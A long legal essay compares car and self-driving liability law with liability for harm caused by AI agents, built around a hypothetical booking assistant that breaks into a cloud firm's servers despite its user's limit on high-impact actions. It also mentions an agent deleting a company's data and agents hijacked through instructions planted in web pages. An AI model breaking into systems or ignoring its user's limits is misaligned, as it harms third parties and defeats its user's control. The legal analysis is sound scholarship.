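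The arrangement depends on insurance. Germany requires keepers to insure their vehicles, under an act whose present form dates from 1965. The victim can claim directly from the insurer, so the insurer usually pays first. When several vehicles cause an accident, their keepers divide the cost mainly according to how much each contributed. Like other forms of strict liability, the keeper's liability is a reason to use the vehicle less as well as to use it safely.

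Shavell criticises the American practice of reserving strict liability for uncommon activities. Germany's experience also counts against it, because cars are among the most common dangerous things people own.

### Rented scooters

Germany long exempted vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, and this exemption came to include electric scooters. Victims therefore had to prove the rider was careless, often without being able to find the rider. The insurance plate on a rented scooter identifies the rental firm but not the customer. Even when victims found the rider, courts often rejected claims over badly parked scooters, because a passer-by or a storm might have knocked the scooter over.

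In May 2026 the German government proposed ending the exemption for scooters. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026) cites insurers' figures for 2023, when rented scooters made up about a fifth of the 990,000 insured scooters but caused about 40% of the harm to third parties. Some of that gap may reflect how often people ride rented scooters and how crowded the streets are there.

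The bill's main aim is to spare victims from having to identify the rider and prove carelessness. Its other justifications are that rental firms take most of the profit and so should carry the matching risk, and that paying for accidents will discourage them from putting too many scooters on the streets. Deutschlandfunk's *Strengere Haftungsregeln bei E-Scooter-Unfällen für Vermieterfirmen* (2026) describes the firms as paying when a victim can't hold the rider liable, but the keeper's liability is wider and applies even when the rider is at the scene.

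Germany's upper house cleared the law on 25 September 2026, and it takes effect at the start of the quarter after its official publication (Hesse 2026, *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter*). Congress had made the opposite choice on rental cars. The German choice makes particular sense where victims can't trace the user, and this is often true of agents, as it is of rented scooters. A company whose servers an agent has entered may be able to trace the connection to a hosting firm, but only the firm that supplies the agent is likely to know which customer gave the agent its task.

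### France's protection of people outside the car

France's traffic accident law, *Loi n° 85-677 du 5 juillet 1985*, known as the Badinter law, applies when a motor vehicle is "involved" in an accident. This is easier to prove than that a driver's mistake caused the accident. The driver or the vehicle's custodian can't avoid liability by pleading force majeure or blaming someone else. Before 1985, according to UNJF, defendants routinely pleaded force majeure or the victim's own fault, and courts usually responded by splitting the liability.

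French law gives the strongest protection to people who weren't driving. An injured pedestrian or cyclist receives full compensation for the injury even if she was careless, unless her fault was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. France's highest civil court defines inexcusable fault as deliberate and exceptionally serious fault that exposes the victim to a danger she should have recognised (*Cour de Cassation*, translated by the University of Texas School of Law). Children under sixteen and people over seventy get even more protection. A driver's own fault, however, can reduce or eliminate the driver's compensation.

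As in Germany, insurance is compulsory and the insurer usually pays first. A guarantee fund covers victims whom nobody else will pay. Drivers and custodians then divide the cost among themselves according to fault, or equally if nobody was at fault. Carbonara and colleagues recommend a similar division, with equal shares only for accidents without negligence. The scholar André Tunc, whose proposals the minister took up, had hoped in 1982 for a rational law of traffic compensation and was disappointed with the one that France passed.

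Ignoring a victim's carelessness when setting compensation is less risky for road accidents than it would be for harm caused by AI agents. Cyclists will still take care because they don't want to be injured, even if someone else pays the hospital bill. A cloud company that could recover every dollar lost to an intruding agent would have less reason to spend money on good security. The case for full compensation is stronger for the people whose data the company holds, since they have no control over its servers.

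### Manufacturers

Early in the twentieth century, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct buyers, with exceptions for products such as mislabelled poisons. Most people bought their cars from dealers, so they had no contract with the manufacturer. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, and he was driving it when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Another company had made the wheel, but there was evidence that Buick would have found the defect if it had inspected the wheel properly.

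In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick owed MacPherson reasonable care even though he had bought his car from a dealer. A manufacturer owes this duty to people other than its direct buyer if it can foresee that a carelessly made product would be dangerous and knows that they will use it without further tests. Later courts extended the protection to bystanders. The claim is for negligence, so the victim must show what the manufacturer did wrong. The rule gives the manufacturer a reason to test the parts it buys, and if it pays a victim, it may have a claim against the supplier of a defective part.

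An agent builder is in much the same position as Buick. It sells a finished product whose most important component comes from another firm, and under this reasoning it can't simply blame that firm. But Buick could have found the bad spokes by an ordinary inspection, whereas no inspection of a model will reveal everything it might do. Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion expressly left open whether the wheel maker, whose position is closest to a model developer's, would also have been liable to the driver. American courts have since allowed claims against makers of defective components.

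Manufacturers long argued that they were not responsible for injuries in crashes that drivers had caused. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering column back into his head. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors replied that cars are not made for colliding. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court rejected that defence because collisions are foreseeable. A manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, though it doesn't have to build a crash-proof car.

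Under *Larsen*, the manufacturer owes only for the extra injury its design caused. If a safer steering column would have reduced a $300,000 injury to $100,000, the manufacturer owes $200,000. A negligent driver who caused the crash may be liable for the full $300,000, but a driver who pays it can recover part of the money from the manufacturer through contribution. This liability gives carmakers a reason to design for other people's mistakes. However, doctors may find it hard to say which injuries a better design would have prevented, and courts have disagreed about who must prove it.

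The same reasoning suits agents well. Users will foreseeably give vague instructions, and agents will foreseeably misread them, so a builder could be negligent for failing to limit the damage. One such limit is a delay before permanent deletion, which might have saved PocketOS's data. PocketOS's loss resembles a crash that hurts only the car's owner. Rules that make owners pay strangers don't help the owner, so PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts or on a claim against the firms that made the agent. *MacPherson* and *Larsen* both involved bodily injury, so a company that has lost data would find it harder to rely on them.

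### Who keeps a rented agent?

German courts identify a vehicle's keeper regardless of who owns it. According to the federal government, the keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has the control that such use requires. Under a long lease, the keeper is normally the customer, who pays the running costs and decides where the car goes. A scooter rental firm, however, remains the keeper while a customer rides one of its scooters.

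Agents fall on both sides of this line. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is plainly the keeper of its agent. A business that subscribes to an agent, pays for each task and sets its permissions is probably the keeper too, although the builder can alter the agent overnight or switch it off. Alice is more like the scooter rider. She uses a service that Company Y runs for the public, and Y controls nearly everything except her request, which suggests that Y is the keeper. But a court could reasonably disagree, because Y doesn't choose the errands.

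An outsider can sometimes take control of an agent by planting instructions in a web page that it reads, which raises the question courts once faced with stolen cars of whether the owner is still liable. French courts decided in 1941 that the owner of a stolen car no longer had custody of it, according to a 1985 report of the French Senate. In Germany, a thief is liable in place of the keeper, but the keeper is liable too if its own fault made the theft possible. Under the German rule, a deployer that left its agent open to a well-known attack would still be liable. The keeper also remains liable when it entrusted the vehicle to the person who misused it, so a deployer couldn't escape liability for an employee who ran the agent on a private errand.

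Under German law, if a lorry and its trailer have different keepers, the victim may also collect from either. The lorry's keeper normally bears the whole cost in the end, unless the trailer made the danger greater than the lorry alone would have posed. The same rule could apply to an agent and an outside tool. In Alice's case the browser tool worked as intended, so its provider might have to pay a victim but could recover everything from the agent's keeper.

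Keeper liability would need two changes before it could do much for people harmed by agents. Section 7 covers only injury and property damage, so it would not help the identity-theft victims in Alice's case or the gym customer who lost a place in the queue. Motor liability also depends on number plates and compulsory insurance. Agents have no general equivalent of either, which is partly why Hugging Face could not at first tell whose models had broken in.

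| Role in a motor accident | Closest role for an agent | Where the match is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | User | The user sets the task, but the agent chooses each action, which makes the software more like the driver, as in an automated car |
| Driver's employer | Deployer whose staff use the agent | The employee may have done nothing wrong |
| Owner or keeper | Deployer | The deployer often rents the agent, and in a consumer service there may be no deployer |
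| Rental firm | Agent builder that runs the agent for its customers | The builder also designed the agent and can change it during the rental |
| Car manufacturer | Agent builder | A carmaker gives up most of its control at sale, while a builder may keep it |
| Maker of a component | Model developer | The model determines far more of the agent's behaviour than a wheel does of a car's |

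## Self-driving cars: how liability moves from the driver to the maker

When a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat may have done nothing careless, so rules that depend on a driver's negligence can leave the victim without a claim. Britain has filled this gap with two statutes, one on compensation and one on criminal responsibility and safety regulation. In a claim for damages, the manufacturer pays last, and only if someone can prove a case against it, although people often describe the statutes as making the manufacturer liable.

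### Britain's two Acts

Suppose a car in Leeds is driving itself when it hits and injures a cyclist. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, she claims directly from the car's insurer. She has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the car had a defect. The insurer pays for death, injury and most property damage, but pays less if the cyclist was careless herself. The person in the driving seat can also claim for his own injuries, unless the accident happened entirely because he carelessly let the car drive itself when he shouldn't have.

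After paying, the insurer can claim from anyone the cyclist could have sued under the ordinary rules, such as the manufacturer, if the car was defective, or another driver who swerved into the car's path. In some cases the insurer can also recover from a policyholder who tampered with the software or skipped an update he should have known was critical to safety.

The insurer therefore takes on the hard part of the case, which is proving the defect. An insurer may see dozens of claims about the same car model and can pay engineers to study them, which a single cyclist can't. If it still can't prove a defect, or if the car hit the cyclist despite being as safe as the law requires, the insurer bears the loss and passes it on to car owners in their premiums. The manufacturer then bears a cost only indirectly, when cars that crash often become expensive to insure and harder to sell.

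Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a firm that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test based on the safety standard of a careful and competent human driver. The person in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge*. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that this person is immune from criminal liability for how the vehicle drives while the automated features are on. If the car jumps a red light, for example, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over and allows enough time, that person again has the duties of an ordinary driver.

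The 2024 Act doesn't give the cyclist a new claim for damages against the self-driving entity. The government can issue a redress notice to an entity that has broken a regulatory requirement, and according to CMS this can cover even "inconvenience" or "annoyance". The 2018 Act doesn't cover such losses, but a redress notice depends on an official deciding to issue one.

Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. The compensation rules of 2018 are already in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026). The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. These permits provide a legal basis for self-driving taxis and buses. Authorisation still needs detailed regulations. The government took evidence on them until 5 March 2026 and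 had not published its response when Simmons & Simmons wrote *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. Under its implementation programme, the government aims for safe deployment by 2027, Highways News reports.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends the British approach as a model for AI agents. It also acknowledges that self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the Acts would get victims paid quickly or improve incentives.

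Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 and 2021 to permit automated driving, but kept the rule that a vehicle's keeper is liable without fault, whether a person or a computer was driving. For harm that an automated system causes, the caps on this liability double to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property. Vehicles without a driver may run only in approved areas, and a human supervisor must be able to shut them down remotely. As in Britain, an insurer that has paid the victim can claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm. A company that builds and runs its own robotaxis is both keeper and manufacturer, so it bears the cost whether or not there was a defect.

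### Benavides v. Tesla

The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and American victims rely mainly on the ordinary law of negligence and product liability. The most important case so far involves the 2019 version of Tesla's Autopilot, which kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance behind other traffic. Engineers class it as Level 2 automation, which means the driver has to keep watching the road.

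On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot held the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but he had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of the road and struck a parked SUV, which hit the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

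McGee was clearly at fault. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The evidence against Tesla appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which Judge Beth Bloom issued before the trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but didn't sound an alarm or brake. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on anyway.

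Tesla also had warning about this driver. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot running. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each contributed substantially, and that a jury could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent. The victims' own experts had conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and that people without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. But under Florida law the victims needed to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash.

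In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.57 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the victims couldn't collect McGee's share from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

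Paying a third of the victims' loss may give a carmaker too little reason to prevent crashes for which it shares the blame with drivers, unless a safety improvement would also persuade a jury that the carmaker was not at fault. The punitive damages raise what Tesla owes to almost twice the entire loss, and awards of this size could lead a carmaker to spend too much on safety or to withdraw a useful feature.

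Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. Much of the argument is about punitive damages, which Florida caps at three times compensatory damages. The two sides disagree about whether to base the cap on the full $129 million or only on Tesla's share.

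| Possible outcome on appeal | Compensatory damages from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Court caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Court limits them to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| Court strikes them out | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
| Court enters judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

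The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury blamed the driver more. The punitive award looks like the weakest part of the verdict, because a Florida appeals court refused in 2025 to allow punitive damages against Tesla in a similar Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*.

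*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the fullest argument against the finding of liability. The victims had faulted the car for lacking three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. None was standard in 2019, and a car with no driver assistance wouldn't have needed them. The Chamber concludes that the verdict rewards companies for leaving out safety technology.

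This worry is reasonable for the braking system, which could have made the car stop for things that weren't there, but much less convincing for the block on unsuitable roads. Autopilot already lowered its top speed away from highways, so the car could tell what kind of road it was on. Tesla's own manual also advised against using the steering function off highways. The Chamber also says McGee overrode every safety feature, but Bloom's order records a dispute over whether the emergency brakes were still active.

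An agent builder could face the same argument. Company Y, which supplied Alice's booking assistant, warns in its terms that the assistant may act unexpectedly. If Y's logs showed that users routinely approved actions without reading them, a court that followed Bloom's reasoning might ask why Y relied on a warning when it could have built in a limit. But *Benavides* is a trial court's decision about a death and a severe injury, and an appeals court may reverse it.

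### The Uber test car

The jury in *Benavides* divided responsibility between a person and a company. But when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian for the first time, prosecutors pursued only the safety driver. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver Uber employed to watch the road, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

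The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it and Uber's self-driving system would not interfere with each other. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one and did too little to check that the remaining one stayed alert. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

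A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but the company had already settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The British immunity would not have helped her, because it applies only to authorised vehicles and she was in the car because it was still being tested.

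Both cases involved a person whose job was to watch a machine that usually worked. People are bad at this, and a company that relies on such a person can end up with someone to blame but little extra safety. An employee who approves an agent's actions all day is in much the same position as Vasquez, but may be watching several agents at once.

### Three proposals for cars without drivers

American scholars have proposed three quite different rules for when most cars drive themselves. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin's *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019) would make manufacturers pay for every bodily injury that arises from the operation of a highly automated vehicle, without proof of a defect. This rule, which they call *manufacturer enterprise responsibility*, would replace lawsuits over these injuries once about a quarter of registered vehicles were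 highly automated. The manufacturer writes the driving software and receives the data from every crash, so it is best placed to prevent the next one. The price of each car would also include the expected cost of its accidents. For a single firm, this matches strict liability in the economic model, which gives the right incentives for both care and the number of cars sold.

Mark Geistfeld argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that existing product liability law could handle most of this shift in liability. He treats the whole fleet as a single driver because every car runs the same software. A manufacturer would meet its design duty if testing before sale showed the fleet to be at least twice as safe as conventional cars and it warned buyers about the remaining risk. It would then owe nothing for a crash in which the system worked as designed, but would still pay if the software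 malfunctioned. This gives manufacturers a clear target and spares courts from judging each manoeuvre. However, liability gives a manufacturer that has reached the target little reason to make its cars safer, and victims and their insurers bear the losses from the remaining accidents.

Steven Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes that when automated cars collide, each side should pay damages to the state instead of to the other side. Suppose two automated cars collide and each suffers $50,000 of damage. If each side is strictly liable to the other, each pays $50,000 and receives $50,000, so each bears only half of the $100,000 cost of the accident. Under Shavell's scheme, each side pays $50,000 to the state and also bears its own $50,000 loss, which adds up to the full cost. Several parties can each bear the whole of one loss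 this way because the state keeps the surplus.

Victims under this scheme would have to rely on their own insurance, which is easier to accept for car owners than for pedestrians. They would also gain nothing by reporting an accident. This would matter a lot for AI agents, whose break-ins can go unnoticed, but hardly matters for collisions because the police usually hear about them anyway.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

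The best reason to apply these rules to agents is that liability should follow control. Interface sorts agents into five levels by the breadth of their tasks, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can access outside systems. At Level 1, a user directs an agent that does a few narrow jobs. At Level 5, the agent decides almost everything and has open access to the web. Users would generally be liable for agents at Levels 1 to 3, while at Levels 4 and 5 liability would shift towards developers. Strict liability might suit Level 5, where some danger remains even if everyone takes care.

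According to the brief, a higher standard of care for builders of Level 5 agents should improve design. Builders would have a reason to sell agents that ask before spending money, but they might also add approval requests mainly to keep the user legally in charge, whether or not anyone reads them. McGee's 23 strikeouts suggest that this kind of control can be worth little. Interface also sees a danger that users who know they won't have to pay will run very autonomous agents carelessly, so it would keep some duty on users to choose and supervise an agent sensibly.

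Alice's assistant is hard to place on this scale. She had told it to ask before any high-impact action, which is the sort of control that goes with the middle levels, but it broke into Z's servers while she slept. A scale based on how an agent is meant to work gives the wrong answer when the agent ignores its limits, and those cases are the most likely to end in court. A self-driving car that gets no response to a request to take over is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop, and the equivalent for Alice's agent was to accept missing the class.

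There is also no agreed way to measure an AI agent's level. The brief's summary places Level 3 in the transition towards developer liability, but its main text leaves liability at that level with the user. Engineers set the levels for cars using a few definite questions, such as whether the human must watch the road. Nobody has settled on equivalent questions for software that might do tasks as different as sorting photos and paying suppliers.

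More is also settled about a car before a case reaches court. The British scheme relies on a regulator's approval of the vehicle, as well as number plates and compulsory insurance, and agents have no equivalent requirements. A car's surroundings are complicated, but roads have shared rules, and a regulator can approve a car for some roads and not others. A general-purpose agent has no fixed operating domain. A builder could create one by limiting the agent to approved websites and accounts, much as Germany limits driverless vehicles to approved areas. The comparison with cars works fairly well for an agent restricted in this way, such as one that only reorders stock from three suppliers.

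Abraham and Rabin's rule suits a manufacturer that controls the car, the software and the updates, but it is harder to apply when several firms split the work. If it applied to an agent builder alone, the model developer and the deployer would have no reason to act, as in the earlier example with three firms. Interface avoids dividing liability by grouping everyone from the model developer to the interface designer as "the developer" and holding them jointly responsible. This helps the victim, who doesn't have to work out which firm was to blame, but the firms still have to settle their shares afterwards.

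Britain's authorised self-driving entity offers a partial answer for AI agents. Carmakers also buy software from suppliers, but one firm has accepted responsibility for the whole vehicle, so the regulator can act without first working out which supplier wrote the faulty code. For an agent, that firm would most naturally be the builder, which chose the model and the tools. The builder would need a right to recover costs from the model developer, and enough information about the model to use that right.

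The limits on which losses are covered are the hardest part of these rules to apply to AI agents. Under the 2018 Act, as under German keeper liability, the identity-theft victims in Alice's case would receive nothing. They would also receive nothing under Abraham and Rabin's rule, which covers only bodily injury. Cars seldom cause purely financial losses on any scale, so rules for cars can exclude such losses without leaving many victims uncompensated. The same exclusion would leave out much of the harm caused by an agent that books, buys and moves data.

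## Negligence: what care each party owes and how fault is proved

Negligence covers almost any activity that foreseeably puts other people at risk, so courts can apply it to AI agents without a new statute. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. In Alice's case, the defendants could contest every element of the claim: duty, breach (the failure to take care), causation and remoteness (whether that type of harm was foreseeable).

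### Duty to a stranger

Singapore's courts ask whether damage was foreseeable, whether the relationship between the parties was close enough (*proximity*), and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty of care. IMDA's working group generally agreed that carelessness by any party in the chain could foreseeably damage Z and its customers. Proximity was harder to establish. Company Y may have been best placed to stop the agent, but it had no dealings with Z, and a duty to Z would look much like a duty to the whole world. The arguments for a duty are that firms intend their agents for large-scale use and that people expect firms to keep fixing security flaws after release.

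The group also thought a disclaimer might limit the duty or prevent it from arising. That makes some sense for Alice, who accepted Y's terms, but it is hard to see why a warning to Alice should reduce what Y owes to Z.

American law recognises only a narrow duty to avoid causing pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan describes a case close to Z's, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database. It damages nothing, but the company spends heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. A human intruder might have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, but tort law would give the company no remedy.

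He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. A general duty not to help others commit fraud would go too far, because a programming teacher could then be sued over a pupil's later crimes. An agent's developer is more closely connected to the wrong, because it made the agent that committed it. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a similar claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud.

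Under this proposal, the model developer would owe Z a duty because breaking into servers is a crime. The New York case supports that result most strongly if the developer's own tests had already shown break-ins, and less strongly if they had found none.

### What reasonable care required of each party

If there is a duty of care, the court asks what a reasonable party in the defendant's position would have done. IMDA's group started from what each party controlled and considered what reasonable care might have required of them in Alice's case.

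| Party | What it could have done | Difficulty in finding it careless |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to follow users' instructions, built in limits against illegal or harmful acts, and told other firms where those limits fail | It can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model |
| Tool provider | Blocked browser actions that led to the break-in | The tool worked correctly, and a block might have helped only if, for example, the agent went through a website known to be harmful |
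| Company Y (agent builder) | Tested whether the assistant obeys instructions and avoids illegal acts, added safeguards if it did badly, and built in human approvals | It warned Alice that the assistant might act unexpectedly |
| Alice (user) | Told the agent to ask before risky steps, and watched it work | She gave the instruction, and constant watching may be too much to expect |
| Z (cloud provider) | Kept up standard security, and perhaps added barriers against agents, such as puzzles that software finds hard to solve | It had standard security, and nobody has settled whether it must guard against agents in particular |
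| People whose data leaked | Chosen where to store their documents | They probably owed nobody a duty |

Alice has the best defence. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and such a person buys an assistant to avoid staying up until midnight. If Z's security was poor, it would recover less in damages and could face claims from its customers.

Members disagreed about how much care the model developer owes. Some would expect it to guard only against general risks, such as false statements and leaked data, and leave risks specific to one use to the firms closer to that use. Others thought it should do more because it has the most control over the model. The disagreement may matter little here. A tendency to break into other people's computers is dangerous in almost any use, so even the narrower duty should include testing for it.

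It is less clear how much testing is enough, because there is no settled standard for how often an agent may disobey its user before selling it becomes careless. Warnings are also hard to judge, because a general-purpose agent can go wrong in too many ways to list, and a general warning that it may act unpredictably gives users little useful information.

### Causation and the agent's written reasoning

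A defendant is normally liable only if the loss would not have happened *but for* its carelessness. Suppose Y never tested how the assistant behaves when it can't reach a file. Z would have to show that a test would have revealed the problem, that Y would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented this break-in.

The agent's behaviour came from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions together. Some members of the Singapore group thought a claimant might never be able to separate these three causes. Experts can examine ordinary code for errors, but nobody can say exactly how many examples a model needs for "proper" training, so it is hard to show that a developer used too few. Other members replied that courts have long dealt with complicated evidence and could adapt gradually.

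The agent's written reasoning suggests that stricter instructions from Alice would have made no difference. If so, she would not be liable in negligence even if a court found her instructions inadequate. But such reasoning is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

Experts could get better evidence by recreating the situation and running the same agent many times, with and without the missing safeguard. If the agent broke in during 40 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and 4 of 1,000 with it, the safeguard would probably have prevented this break-in. The test requires access to the same version of the model and to Y's software, both of which the defendants control.

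A defendant can also argue that the identity thieves caused the losses of the people whose data leaked. A court may well reject this argument, because identity theft is one of the main dangers of a data leak.

### Type of harm and manner of harm

A loss is too remote if harm of that type was not reasonably foreseeable when the defendant was careless. The exact way the harm came about generally doesn't matter. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an unexpected explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there.

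Some members of IMDA's group applied this reasoning to agents. A company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will cause financial losses somehow. On this view, Y could be liable without having foreseen a break-in at Z. Others thought the break-in was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant that runs errands. The result depends on how broadly a court describes the harm, because "financial loss" covers almost anything an agent might do and "loss from an attack on a cloud company" covers very little.

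Members also disagreed about whether harm is foreseeable just because agents are known to be unpredictable. One view was that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk. But foreseeability is supposed to limit liability, and it could not do so if knowing that something might go wrong were enough to make harm foreseeable.

Since the group met, it has become hard for a model developer to argue that a break-in is an unforeseeable type of event. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. A developer can still point out that test conditions differed from ordinary use, and Alice could still plausibly say that she had no idea a break-in was possible.

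### The UK statement on misuse and autonomous acts

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how existing English law would deal with harm that nobody intended. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, and its other members are practising lawyers and academics. The final statement of July 2026 doesn't bind the courts, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to influence their decisions.

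The taskforce treats misuse by a criminal quite differently from an AI system's own acts. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that, on misuse, the taskforce compares AI developers to knife makers. A knife maker knows that some buyers may stab people, but the attacker's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation. Similarly, an AI developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the firm should have used its power to prevent the misuse. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the firm to be liable.

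The taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable if the AI acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This exception differs from remoteness, which depends on whether the type of harm was foreseeable. A defendant that could foresee financial loss might therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen an assistant hacking a server.

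The statement does not settle which firm would pay. According to Freshfields, it says that developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses than careless users or developers of narrowly targeted applications. In Alice's case, this suggests that Y is more likely to be liable, because it chose to sell the model as a personal assistant.

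In the taskforce's view, a victim's carelessness can reduce damages but never eliminate them. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's examples of a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. Such a reduction could matter to a business like PocketOS, which chose the agent that deleted its data.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts traces the rule to arguments like Air Canada's. After its customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline claimed, unsuccessfully, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

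The statute doesn't create strict liability, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Alice's case arose in California, Y could not escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Neither could Alice, because she used the agent. Y could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in, or that the model developer's training was to blame.

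In practice, the forbidden argument may be hard to tell apart from the permitted ones. A company cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to act on its own, but it may have a defence if no reasonable company could have expected the agent to do what it did. The law will matter most when a defendant's only argument is that the agent acted independently.

### When everyone was careful

If all the parties in Alice's case took reasonable care, as IMDA's group thought possible, Z and its customers recover nothing in negligence. The result is generally the same in English law, because without a contract or a finding of fault the loss stays with whoever suffered it. This loss is the expected harm that victims bore in the earlier example of three careful firms.

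Members did not agree on who should bear such losses. They suggested looking at what each party disclosed, whether the parties that benefit from the agent also carry its risks, and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. These factors probably favour the victims in Alice's case, who received no warning, gained nothing from the assistant and never relied on it.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose models, partly because it applies broadly. It covers a model that harms outsiders while the developer is using it internally, a model stolen because of poor security, and a model that a company gives away. Product liability may not cover these cases because it generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution.

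His other reason concerns benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal money from a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer strictly liable for the theft would have good reason to restrict such lessons, although most students would use them honestly. Under negligence, a court can ask whether offering the lessons was reasonable. Judges can also dismiss whole classes of claim early, much as they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether buyers have a driving licence.

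Shavell and Herbosch would both answer this concern with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would take the money and still block any feature that might lead to a claim. The subsidy would have to reward particular features in particular circumstances, and he doubts that any government could run such a scheme.

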